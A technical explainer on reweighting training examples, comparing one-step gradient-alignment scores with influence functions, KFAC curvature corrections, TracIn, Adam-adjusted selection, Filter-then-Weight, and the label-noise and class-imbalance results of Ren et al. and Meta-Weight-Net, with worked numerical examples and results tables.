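Influence here means the rate at which extra weight on an example lowers the trusted loss, so a positive number is good. In a model with two parameters, a Hessian of $\mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$ and a target gradient of $(1, 1)$, the inverse Hessian divides the first entry of each example's gradient by 10 and the second by 0.1. An example with gradient $(2, 0)$ has an alignment score of 2 and an influence of $2/10 = 0.2$, while one with gradient $(0, 1)$ has a score of 1 and an influence of $1/0.1 = 10$. An example with gradient $(1, -0.5)$ has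 a positive score of 0.5 but a negative influence of $0.1 - 5 = -4.9$.

The two sets of numbers are the ends of a continuous range. Start from the trained parameters, keep the extra weight on example $i$ and run $T$ steps of gradient descent. To first order, the parameters have then moved by

$$-\epsilon\,\alpha \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} (I - \alpha H)^k \, \nabla f_i.$$

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) gives this derivation. With $T = 1$, the sum is the identity matrix, which gives the one-step formula. As $T$ grows, $\alpha$ times the sum approaches $H^{-1}$ if the steps are small enough to converge. With a step size of 0.1, the rate at which extra weight lowers the trusted loss changes as follows.

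| Gradient | Alignment score | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 100 steps | At convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 6.3 | 10 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −3.1 | −4.9 |

The order of the first two examples reverses at the third step, and the last example turns harmful at the same step. The relevant column depends on how long the weight stays in place. Someone who wants to delete suspect examples and retrain needs the influence, because the decision holds for a whole training run. The alignment score is right for a weight that lasts one step, if the aim is the lowest trusted loss immediately afterwards. Ren and colleagues reset the weights at every step, but an example that scores well each time it comes up receives something close to a lasting weight, so its effect on the final model can be nearer to the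 right-hand side of the table.

The influence function applies under narrower conditions, though. Its derivation assumes the model is at a minimum of a strictly convex loss, and a neural network early in training is far from a minimum. Even a trained network is seldom at an exact minimum, and its Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, in which case the loss curves downwards in some directions. Koh and Liang handle this by using a convex approximation of the loss around the parameters where training stopped. The alignment score needs no such approximation and applies at any point in training.

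Where the conditions hold, the estimates are accurate. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The changes in loss on the test image closely matched the predictions.

Koh and Liang (2017) showed that without the inverse Hessian, in a model that separates 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appears helpful and every image with the other label appears harmful. In the layer formula, the dot product of two images' pixel values is never negative, so the sign of the score depends only on whether the labels agree. With the inverse Hessian restored, many images with the same label as the test image were harmful. One was a 7 that the model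 treated as so different from the test image that training on it made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7.

### What the curvature correction gains in practice

Inverting the Hessian of a network with millions of parameters is out of the question, but the influence function needs only the product $H^{-1}\nabla G$. Once that vector is known, the influence of every training example is a dot product with it, so the correction amounts to replacing the target gradient. Koh and Liang estimate the vector with the recursion

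$$v_0 = \nabla G, \qquad v_j = \nabla G + (I - H)\,v_{j-1},$$

using a single random training example to estimate $H$ each time. Stopping at $v_0$ gives back the alignment score. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 iterations and averaged ten repeats, which is affordable for one trained model. Reweighting needs a new target gradient at every training step, so it needs something cheaper.

Liao and colleagues use Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which treats each layer separately and exploits the outer-product form of the layer's gradient. For each layer it stores two matrices: $A_l$, the average outer product of the layer's input with itself, and $B_l$, which is built in the same way from error signals. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters and a Hessian block with a trillion entries, while the two KFAC matrices have two million entries between them. The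 inverse of the approximate block follows from the inverses of the two matrices, and the layer formula for the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(z_{j,l-1}^{v\,\top} A_l^{-1} z_{i,l-1}\big)\big(g_{j,l}^{v\,\top} B_l^{-1} g_{i,l}\big).$$

Each dot product now has an inverse matrix in the middle, so the input factor can be negative even when all inputs are positive. Suppose two input features usually rise and fall together, so that $A_l$ has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. The inputs $(1, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 1)$ have a plain dot product of 0.4, but inserting $A_l^{-1}$ changes it to about −2.8, because the two inputs depart from the usual pattern in opposite ways.

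To see how much this matters for reweighting, Liao and colleagues trained a network on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) in which the classes shrink steadily from the largest to the smallest. The trusted set had 10 images per class. They used the hypergradient to train a Meta-Weight-Net, a small second network that turns an example's loss into its weight. They compared three ways of calculating the hypergradient: the original one-step method; SAMA, which also replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix but is designed for large models; and KFAC. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The imbalance factor is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, and the means cover five factors from 10 to 200.

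| | No reweighting | One-step | SAMA | KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, factor 200 | 65.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10, factor 10 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10, mean | 75.5 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-100, factor 200 | 34.4 | 36.0 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| CIFAR-100, factor 10 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 60.8 |
| CIFAR-100, mean | 44.5 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 47.3 |

Reweighting with the one-step method gained 2.3 points on average over ordinary training, and KFAC added another 0.7. KFAC had the highest accuracy in eight of the ten settings, but no variation between runs is reported, so the smaller gaps may be chance. Liao and colleagues write that KFAC beats SAMA by up to 1.1 points under severe imbalance, but that gap occurs at an imbalance factor of 10, the mildest they tested. At a factor of 200 on CIFAR-100, KFAC did worst of the three methods. KFAC also differs from the one-step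 method in more than its use of curvature. KFAC and SAMA made ten model updates for every update of the weighting network, whereas the one-step method used its original code with a single-step approximation. Comparing KFAC with SAMA is therefore a better test of the effect of curvature alone, and KFAC's average lead over SAMA was 0.4 points.

The class-imbalance experiments don't include running times, but Liao and colleagues timed the same methods when training BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to classify text with partly wrong labels. When they trained the whole model, KFAC took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long as SAMA on the three datasets and about 10 to 11 times as long as training without reweighting. Its accuracy was 3.9 to 5.0 points higher than SAMA's. Two solvers that approximate the inverse Hessian iteratively, as Koh and Liang do, took 3.4 to 8.4 times as long as SAMA.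 They were no more accurate than KFAC on any of the three datasets, though on one the gap was within the variation between runs. KFAC's running time also depends on how often the software refreshes the two matrices. With an image classifier, refreshing them every ten steps instead of every step cut the time per step from 0.69 to 0.26 seconds, while the best test loss rose from 1.24 to 1.35.

A curvature correction thus seems to help most when the labels are wrong and the model is large, and to help little for rare classes on small images. A simpler test by the same authors directly measures the error in approximating the inverse Hessian. In linear regression with 100 examples, they replaced the inverse with the identity matrix times the best possible constant. The relative error was 17% with 10 parameters and 49% with 500. KFAC's error stayed below 1%, but KFAC is exact for linear regression,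 so the test favours it.

### The steps that come after

Even with the right curvature, a method that looks only one step ahead is biased toward immediate gains. Wu, Mengye Ren (the lead author of the reweighting paper) and colleagues studied this bias in a related problem, the automatic choice of a step size, in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018). They analysed a loss whose curvature varies by direction, with gradient noise like that of small-batch SGD.

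Suppose the loss has the two curvatures from the previous example, with its minimum at the origin and the model at $(0, 10)$. The loss is then $\frac{1}{2}(10 \times 0^2 + 0.1 \times 10^2) = 5$. Suppose also, as Wu and colleagues do in their experiments, that the variance of the gradient's random error in each direction equals the curvature there. One step of size 0.1 brings the model 1% closer to the minimum in the flat direction, but the random error moves it away from the minimum in the steep direction, and the expected loss rises to 5.40. A step of 0.01 lowers the expected loss slightly, to 4.995, and is very close to the best choice for a single step. After 100 steps, though, the expected loss is 4.12 with a step size of 0.01 and 1.17 with a step size of 0.1.

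Choosing the step size afresh at every step to minimise the next loss makes it shrink far too quickly, a problem called short-horizon bias. A smaller step immediately reduces the random movement in steep directions, while the lost progress in flat directions shows up only later. Wu and colleagues prove that the greedy choice is optimal if the curvature is the same in every direction and SGD has no momentum, or if the gradient has no random error, but neural network training meets neither condition. In their network experiments, step sizes chosen by looking 100 steps ahead were still too small by several orders of magnitude.

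Wu and colleagues' results concern step sizes and momentum, so they do not carry over directly to example weights. Ren and colleagues also divide the weights by their sum, which removes the most obvious route to the same failure because the weights cannot all shrink together. The relative weights can still be affected. Suppose the model is at $(1, 10)$, where each direction contributes 5 to the loss, and the trusted loss has the same shape. The target gradient is $(10, 1)$, so an example with gradient $(1, 0)$ gets ten times the weight of one with gradient $(0, 1)$. Yet an ordinary gradient step of size 0.1 would completely correct the error in the steep direction, while halving the error in the flat direction would take 69 steps. The score therefore gives most of the weight to the example that helps correct the error that would soon have disappeared anyway. No experiment in Wu and colleagues'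 paper tests how much this harms a reweighted network.

One response is to add up the scores over the whole run. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call this method TracIn. If every step uses a single example, the total change in the trusted loss is the sum of the changes at each step, and each change belongs to one example. To first order, the credit of example $i$ is

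$$\sum_{t \,:\, i \text{ used at step } t} \alpha_t \, \nabla f_i(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla G(\theta_t),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size at step $t$. Each term is an alignment score times the step size. Calculating every term would mean computing a target gradient at every step, so the practical version adds up the products only at saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. As *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains, this assumes that training uses every example once between checkpoints.

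The approximations are rough. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumption of single-example batches and plain SGD unrealistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The sum also overrates outliers because the dot product favors large gradients.

TracIn also differs from the influence function because it credits an example with the change in the trusted loss at each use and ignores what later steps do to that change. In the running example with a step size of 0.1, it gives full credit to displacements in both the steep and flat directions, even though the steep one disappears at the next step, because $1 - 0.1 \times 10 = 0$. The flat one keeps 99% of its size per step, so 37% of it remains after 100 steps.

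The other response is to recompute the scores during training, as the method of Ren and colleagues does. Results from language models support this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterUCB*, cite earlier work which found that one-step scores lose their value after many training steps. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the highest-scoring 5% of a data pool and tested it on four benchmarks. One method, LESS, selected the data once, using scores added up over four checkpoints of a trial run. Another, called Dynamic, used only the current scores but selected the data again at the start of each of the four passes through it. LESS averaged 36.3 and Dynamic 38.0, compared with 32.5 for random selection. Most of the difference between LESS and Dynamic came from a benchmark of questions in many languages, where Dynamic scored 57.6 and LESS 53.2. On grade-school mathematics, they scored almost the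 same.

In reinforcement learning the case for frequent rescoring is stronger, because the training signal comes from the model's own answers, which change as it trains. In each round of GradAlign, the method of Yang and colleagues, the current model makes 16 attempts at each problem in a small trusted set and in a pool of 5,120 candidates. The method calculates a gradient for each problem from the successes and failures, then keeps the quarter of the candidates whose gradients agree best with the trusted set's. The model trains on those problems with 128 attempts at each, and the next round starts with new attempts.

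Yang and colleagues argue that a method like this can omit the Hessian, because each candidate contributes to only a few updates before the scores change. Their results suggest that first-order scores are at least useful. In the coin-flip experiment, the model solved 44.4% of the problems in held-out mathematics competitions after 100 steps, compared with 37.2% with random selection. The scores became less reliable during training, though, with corrupted problems rising from 17.8% of the selection at the start to 29.9% at step 100. In another test, they wanted the model to improve on number puzzles, which were only 12% of the pool. These puzzles made up 92.9% of the first selection and 62.1% of the selection at step 50, and test accuracy reached 34.0%, compared with 10.4% with random selection.

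Yang and colleagues put the added computation at about 65%. The settings they list, with at most 200 trusted problems, give about 52%. The figure would be near 65% if the model attempted each trusted problem 128 times instead of 16.

### Adam instead of plain gradient descent

The derivation of the alignment score assumes that the parameters move straight along the weighted gradient. Most large models train with Adam, which keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and updates each parameter by

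$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon},$$

where the hats mark a correction for the first few steps and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients have been large takes smaller steps relative to its gradient. Extra weight on example $i$ adds a multiple of $\nabla f_i$ to the running average. It also changes $\hat v_t$, but only slightly, because Adam usually gives the newest squared gradient a share of one in a thousand. If the effect on $\hat v_t$ is ignored, the trusted loss falls in proportion to

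$$\sum_{k} \frac{\nabla G_k \, (\nabla f_i)_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k} + \varepsilon},$$

with $k$ running over the parameters. This is the alignment score with a different scale for each parameter.

In the running example, the scale turns out to be halfway to the influence function. If the random error in the gradient is much larger than its average, and its variance equals the curvature as Wu and colleagues assume, then $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is about $\sqrt{10} = 3.16$ for the first parameter and $\sqrt{0.1} = 0.316$ for the second. The scores of the three examples become

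| Gradient | One step of SGD | One step of Adam | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3.16 | 10 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | −1.26 | −4.9 |

A single Adam step already reverses the order and flips the sign, so when Adam trains the model, the plain score is wrong about even the next step. In a real network, Adam's scaling may not be close to the inverse Hessian, because gradient noise is only roughly related to curvature and Adam scales each parameter separately, while the Hessian also contains the interactions between parameters.

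Momentum also delays a gradient's effect. With Adam's usual settings, a new gradient gets a weight of one tenth in the running average, and most of its effect comes over the following steps. A one-step score misses this later effect. The ranking within a batch does not change, because momentum reduces every example's immediate effect by the same factor.

### Redundant examples in the same batch

Separate scores also ignore what the other examples in the batch already contribute. If the trusted loss has Hessian $H_v$ at the current parameters, a weighted step changes it to approximately

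$$G(\theta_t) - \alpha \sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j \, \nabla f_i^{\top} H_v \nabla f_j.$$

The alignment scores account for the middle term. The last term contains a product for every pair of examples, and that product is large when both examples push the model in the same steep direction.

Influence functions have the same weakness when used to predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the influences of its examples. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a group can move the optimal parameters a long way, so the first-order estimate can be inaccurate. For linear models, their second-order estimate agreed better with the true effect across groups of different sizes and types. The problem matters for reweighting because a single step can set the weights of a large part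 of a batch to zero, rather than changing one weight slightly.

*Filter-then-Weight* (Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the optimiser and the redundancy. It is a method for fine-tuning, in which a language model that already has general training learns from further examples. It weights the selected examples so that their combined gradient is as close as possible to a target gradient adjusted for Adam. At each step it draws a pool of candidates four times as large as the training batch and proceeds as follows.

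1. Average the gradients of a small trusted batch and divide each entry by Adam's current scale for that parameter. This gives the preconditioned target.
2. Select the candidate whose gradient has the largest dot product with the target.
3. Subtract that candidate's gradient from the target and select the next candidate by its dot product with the remainder. Repeat until the batch is full.
4. Find the non-negative weights that make the weighted sum of the selected gradients closest to the preconditioned target, with a small penalty on large weights. This is a non-negative least-squares problem.
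5. Update the model with Adam, using the weighted gradient.

Applying the scale to the target saves the work of rescaling every candidate's gradient, and the dot products come out the same.

Suppose the preconditioned target is $(1, 1)$ and a batch has room for two examples. The candidates are two copies of an example with gradient $(0.9, 0.3)$ and one example with gradient $(0.1, 0.9)$. The copies score 1.2 each and the other example scores 1.0, so selecting by separate scores takes both copies. The greedy filter takes one copy and subtracts its gradient from the target, leaving $(0.1, 0.7)$. The second copy now scores 0.30 and the other example 0.64, so the filter takes the other example. Least squares then gives weights of about 1.03 and 0.77, which make the weighted sum exactly $(1, 1)$. Non-negative weights on the two copies cannot come near the target, because every such combination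 points in the direction $(0.9, 0.3)$.

The experiments used two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. The selection methods could train on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction-response pairs. The tests were TyDiQA, a set of questions in 11 languages, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Among the competing methods, LESS ranks examples by scoring each one separately, taking the Adam optimizer into account; GREATS lowers an example's score if the selection already contains similar ones; and GRAD-MATCH recalculates all the weights each time it adds an example. The figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for TyDiQA and accuracy in per cent for MMLU, both at the end of the budget.

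| | No fine-tuning | No selection | LESS | GREATS | GRAD-MATCH | Filter-then-Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA, Llama | 12.7 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 47.2 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| TyDiQA, Qwen | 20.9 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 42.7 | 43.1 | 44.8 |
| MMLU, Llama | 28.1 | 28.7 | 29.7 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 30.9 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 45.9 | 46.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 46.2 |

Filter-then-Weight beat the other three selection methods in every row, leading the best of them by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Several of these leads are within the variation between runs. On TyDiQA with Llama, for example, Filter-then-Weight led GREATS by 1.5 points, but its standard deviation was 2.7. On MMLU with Qwen, training without selection did best. On TyDiQA, all the selection methods beat training without selection by a larger margin, so most of the benefit there comes from choosing relevant data at all, which scoring each example separately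 already does well.

The ablation experiments used Llama on TyDiQA and removed one part of the method at a time to test which parts matter. The table shows the mean F1 score and standard deviation.

| Selection | Weights | Best checkpoint | End of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plain scores | Equal | 47.0 ± 1.4 | 47.0 ± 1.4 |
| Greedy filter, plain gradients | Least squares | 46.4 ± 6.1 | 45.7 ± 5.3 |
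| Highest Adam-adjusted scores | Equal | 47.2 ± 2.6 | 46.9 ± 0.9 |
| Highest Adam-adjusted scores | Least squares | 48.7 ± 1.9 | 45.1 ± 1.2 |
| Greedy filter, Adam-adjusted target | Least squares | 48.9 ± 1.7 | 48.7 ± 2.7 |

The greedy filter has the clearest support. With the same weighting, it finished 3.6 points ahead of selection by the highest separate scores, although the two were level at their best checkpoints. Adjusting for Adam made almost no difference to selection with equal weights, but with least squares, leaving out the adjustment lowered the final score by three points and made the results much less stable, with a standard deviation of more than five points.

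Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues conclude that the weights themselves help, comparing the full method with the version that uses Adam-adjusted scores and equal weights. That version also lacks the greedy filter, so the comparison changes two parts at once. No tested variant combines the greedy filter with an Adam-adjusted target and equal weights, so the gain from the least-squares weights alone is unknown.

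The experiments support the rule against negative weights. With negative weights allowed, training diverged within a few hundred steps. Many gradients in a language model point in similar directions, so an unrestricted solver can match the target by adding one large gradient and subtracting another that is nearly the same, which moves the model away from some of its training examples. This test used only one run, but Ren and colleagues had given the same instability as their reason for excluding negative weights.

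Filter-then-Weight's objective is only loosely connected to the second-order formula above. If $H_v$ is the identity matrix, expanding the squared distance between the target and the combined gradient gives the same two kinds of term. But the formula multiplies the pairwise term by the learning rate, about 0.0001 in fine-tuning, and the squared distance does not. Under that assumption, Filter-then-Weight penalises redundancy about 10,000 times as heavily as the change in the trusted loss over one step would justify. The Filter-then-Weight paper describes this as a useful restraint on large updates that would overfit a noisy target. The greedy filter has an advantage at the end of training but not at the best checkpoint, which is consistent with the idea that variety helps over many steps.

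Replacing the identity matrix in Filter-then-Weight's pairwise term with a KFAC approximation, a more accurate estimate of the Hessian, gave no consistent improvement and required much more computation per step. The paper suggests that fine-tuning with small added matrices, which leaves about 99% of the model unchanged, already captures most of the relevant curvature. This result is consistent with the gains that Liao and colleagues report, because the two methods use curvature for different purposes. Liao and colleagues put the inverse Hessian of the training loss between a training gradient and the target gradient to estimate the training example's effect on the trained model. Filter-then-Weight puts the Hessian of the trusted loss between two training gradients to estimate how much they overlap in the next step.

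On a current graphics processor, a step of Filter-then-Weight took 6.5 seconds. Training on all four batches from which it selects took 5.8 seconds, so the reported overhead is 12%. But Filter-then-Weight updates the model only once per step, and an ordinary update on one batch would take about a quarter of the 5.8 seconds. Selection and weighting therefore make each update take about 4.5 times as long. GRAD-MATCH took 12.1 seconds per step. LESS, which scores each example separately, took 4.1 seconds, so accounting for redundancy between examples added about 2.4 seconds.

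## Wrong labels and rare classes

The one-step score is a rough estimate, but it may still be good enough to identify mislabelled and rare examples. Ren et al. (2018) tested this on standard image datasets, where they could introduce each problem deliberately and knew which images it affected.

### The 2018 experiments

Ren et al. created a rare class by selecting 5,000 MNIST images of the digits 4 and 9, with up to 200 times as many 9s as 4s. At that ratio, about 25 of the images show a 4. They trained LeNet, a small early image network, for 8,000 steps with batches of 100, or about 160 passes through the data. The trusted set was five images of each digit, taken from the training images so that the method had no extra data. They compared the method with weights inversely proportional to class size, batches with equal numbers of each digit, training on only the highest-loss 9s, and random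 weights. Over ten random splits, the method's average error rose by about 2 percentage points at a ratio of 200 to 1, while the other methods did far worse.

To test their method on wrong labels, Ren and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in two ways. With uniform flips, each corrupted label became any other class at random, and they trained a WideResNet-28-10 with 1,000 trusted images. With background flips, every corrupted label became the same class, which imitates annotators who overlook an object and leave the picture marked as background. For these they trained a smaller network, ResNet-32, with ten trusted images per class. The rival methods do not use a trusted set during training, so Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned most of them on the trusted images afterwards. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals from five random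 splits.

| | Uniform, CIFAR-10 | Uniform, CIFAR-100 | Background, CIFAR-10 | Background, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.97 ± 0.62 | 50.66 ± 0.24 | 59.54 ± 2.16 | 37.82 ± 0.69 |
| Ordinary training, fine-tuned | 78.66 ± 0.44 | 54.52 ± 0.40 | 82.82 ± 0.93 | 54.23 ± 1.75 |
| Earlier method, fine-tuned | 78 | 59 | 85.86 ± 0.63 | 55.75 ± 1.26 |
| Random weights | 86.06 ± 0.32 | 58.01 ± 0.37 | 69.51 ± 1.36 | 36.56 ± 0.44 |
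| Random weights, fine-tuned | 86.55 ± 0.24 | 58.54 ± 0.52 | not reported | not reported |
| Ren and colleagues | 86.92 ± 0.19 | 61.34 ± 2.06 | 86.73 ± 0.48 | 59.30 ± 0.60 |

The earlier method for uniform flips is MentorNet, a second network that takes an example's past losses and outputs a weight. Its figures come from the MentorNet paper and have no intervals. The earlier method for background flips is S-Model, which adds a layer that models how the labels were corrupted.

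The method had the highest accuracy in all four columns, but its lead varied. On CIFAR-100 it beat the best fine-tuned competing method by 2.3 points with uniform flips and 3.5 points with background flips. On CIFAR-10 with background flips, two baselines came within a point of it, and their intervals overlap with the method's. One was fine-tuned S-Model, and the other (85.98 ± 0.47) weighted each class according to its true share of wrong labels.

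Ren and colleagues also took a model halfway through training and gave it a batch of images it had never seen, some with background flips. Most of the mislabelled images got a weight of zero. This is direct evidence that the scores detect wrong labels, at least for images the model has not had the chance to memorise. Reweighting also prevented a later drop in accuracy. With ordinary training, the network began to lose accuracy soon after the first cut in the learning rate, as it fitted the wrong labels, but the reweighted network kept its accuracy until training ended at 80,000 steps.

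### How far random weights get

The random-weights baseline draws a number $z_i$ from a standard normal distribution for every image at every step and sets

$$w_i = \frac{\max(z_i, 0)}{\sum_k \max(z_k, 0)}.$$

Random weights do not depend on the image, its label or the trusted set. With uniform label flips on CIFAR-10, they still raised accuracy from 68.0% to 86.1%, 18 of the 19 points that the full method gained. After fine-tuning, they reached 86.55%, against 86.92% for the method, and the two intervals overlap.

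Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. About half the images in each batch get zero weight, and the rest get unequal weights. For a large batch, the variance of the gradient's random error is about $\pi$ times its usual value, so a batch of 100 images is about as noisy as an equally weighted batch of 32. Fitting a wrong label takes many updates in the same direction, and the extra noise probably makes that harder.

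Avoiding memorisation is enough only if the labels are still right on average. Suppose that, judging by everything visible in an image, its true class is $c$ with probability $p$. With 40% uniform flips on CIFAR-10, the label is $c$ with probability

$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,\frac{1-p}{9},$$

which rises with $p$. The likeliest true class therefore stays the likeliest label, and a network that learns the average pattern gives the right answer. Background flips break this. If the image is certainly not background, its label is $c$ with probability $0.6\,p$ and "background" with probability 0.4, so $c$ is the likelier label only if $p$ exceeds two thirds. For any less clear image, the best prediction of the label is the wrong answer, however little the network memorises. CIFAR-100 has many classes that look alike, and there random weights did slightly worse than ordinary training with background flips.

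With background flips, random weights did about as well as ordinary training on CIFAR-100 but ten points better on CIFAR-10, although Ren and colleagues describe the two as comparable. On CIFAR-10, random weights still trailed the full method by 17 points. That gap overstates the value of the scores, because nobody fine-tuned the random-weights model on the trusted images in this setting, and fine-tuning alone improved ordinary training by 23 points. The published table also gives the same CIFAR-100 figure, 36.56 ± 0.44, for random weights and for the baseline that knew the noise rates, so one is probably a copying error.

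High accuracy under uniform flips is therefore weak evidence that gradient agreement finds wrong labels. The method also gives many images in each batch a weight of zero, so some of its accuracy may come from the same regularisation. Better evidence comes from CIFAR-100, where the method beat random weighting with fine-tuning by 2.8 points under uniform flips, and from inspecting the weights.

### Meta-Weight-Net

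Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, point to instability in weights that restart from zero at every step. They tracked ten mislabelled images through training with 40% uniform label flips, and the weights from the method of Ren and colleagues varied far more from one pass to the next than their own did. Their alternative is the small network that Liao and colleagues later trained with different hypergradients. It has one hidden layer of 100 units and maps an example's loss to a weight between 0 and 1. Its parameters $\phi$ carry over from step to step, so it gradually learns a curve $V(\text{loss};\phi)$ that assigns a weight to every loss.

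Training the curve uses the same look-ahead step as before, except that the weights in it come from the current curve instead of being zero. Differentiating the trusted loss with respect to $\phi$ gives the update

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \frac{\alpha\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \,\frac{\partial V(f_i;\phi)}{\partial \phi}\Big|_{\phi_t},$$

where $\beta$ is the step size for the curve and $s_i$ is the alignment score, with the target gradient taken at the look-ahead parameters. An example with a positive score pushes the curve up at its own loss, and one with a negative score pushes it down there.

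Suppose the curve is $1/(1+e^{-(a+b\,\text{loss})})$ with $a = b = 0$, so that every example has a weight of 0.5. A batch contains one example with a loss of 0.2 and a score of 1, and another with a loss of 2.3 and a score of −1. Their effects on $a$ cancel. The derivative of the weight with respect to $b$ is $0.25 \times \text{loss}$, so their contributions to $b$ sum to $0.25 \times (0.2 - 2.3) = -0.525$. If $b$ changes by that amount, the two weights become 0.47 and 0.23, and the weight of any other example with a loss of 3 drops to 0.17, even though its gradient was not used.

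Shu and colleagues found that the curve took the shape an expert would have chosen. It rose with the loss when some classes were rare and fell when labels were flipped uniformly at random. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs whose labels come from sellers' descriptions, it first rose and then fell, giving moderately hard images more weight than easy ones or probable errors. Accuracy on that dataset was 73.7%, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training.

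A single curve must give the same weight to any two examples with the same loss. In the earlier case of the white vehicles, the gradient score could distinguish a real ambulance from a mislabelled van when the trusted set held a similar photograph. Meta-Weight-Net cannot do this, because the trusted set affects only the shape of the curve. *CMW-Net* (2022), a successor, partly addresses this limitation by making the curve depend on the class as well.

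The experiments of Shu and colleagues also provide a second test of the 2018 method, with rare classes in more realistic proportions. Like Liao and colleagues later, they used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each class is smaller than the one before, with ten trusted images per class. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-32, in per cent, at several imbalance factors. The column for class-size weights shows results for a fixed formula that needs no trusted set.

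| | Ordinary training | Class-size weights | Ren and colleagues | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, factor 200 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10, factor 100 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10, factor 10 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 92.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-100, factor 200 | 34.8 | 36.2 | 33.4 | 37.9 |
| CIFAR-100, factor 100 | 38.3 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 42.1 |
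| CIFAR-100, factor 10 | 55.7 | 58.0 | 53.7 | 58.5 |
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 70.5 | 70.5 | 64.1 | 70.4 |

The large gains on MNIST did not carry over. The class-size formula beat the method of Ren and colleagues in 11 of 12 settings, including the factors of 20 and 50 that the table leaves out. The method also lost 3.6 and 6.4 points when there was nothing to correct, because it still gave many good images no weight. Ren and colleagues had described this loss on clean data as slight. A rival team ran these comparisons, so the results call for some caution, but the method has no settings of its own that the team could have tuned badly.

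On wrong labels, the method of Ren et al. did better than ordinary training but worse than Meta-Weight-Net. With 60% uniform label noise on CIFAR-100, ordinary training reached 30.9% accuracy, the method of Ren et al. 48.2% and Meta-Weight-Net 58.8%.

Later tests of Meta-Weight-Net have been less favourable. In *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped uniformly and 5,000 clean images. Meta-Weight-Net peaked at 88.0% accuracy but finished at 72.6%, barely above the 71.3% of ordinary training. Shu and colleagues had reported 89.3% with a fifth as many clean images. They trained for 40 passes through the data and cut the learning rate for the last four, while Lin and colleagues trained for 100 passes and cut it for the last 40. A low learning rate gives a network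 time to memorise wrong labels. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because ordinary training fell to 68.1% even with the shorter schedule.

Another possible reason is the design of the curve. Once the network has memorised a wrong label, the loss on that example is low, so a curve that decreases as the loss rises gives it a high weight, which reinforces the memorisation. Flips between similar classes did less damage. With 40% of labels flipped this way, Meta-Weight-Net finished at 87.2% accuracy and ordinary training at 79.9%.

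### Do the weights matter in the end?

Some researchers doubt that any weighting scheme can change what a large network eventually learns. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports experiments with fixed class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

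Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give a general argument (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training). They start with a linear model that has more parameters than training examples, trained with squared loss. Each step changes the parameters by

$$-\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \, x_i \,(\theta \cdot x_i - y_i),$$

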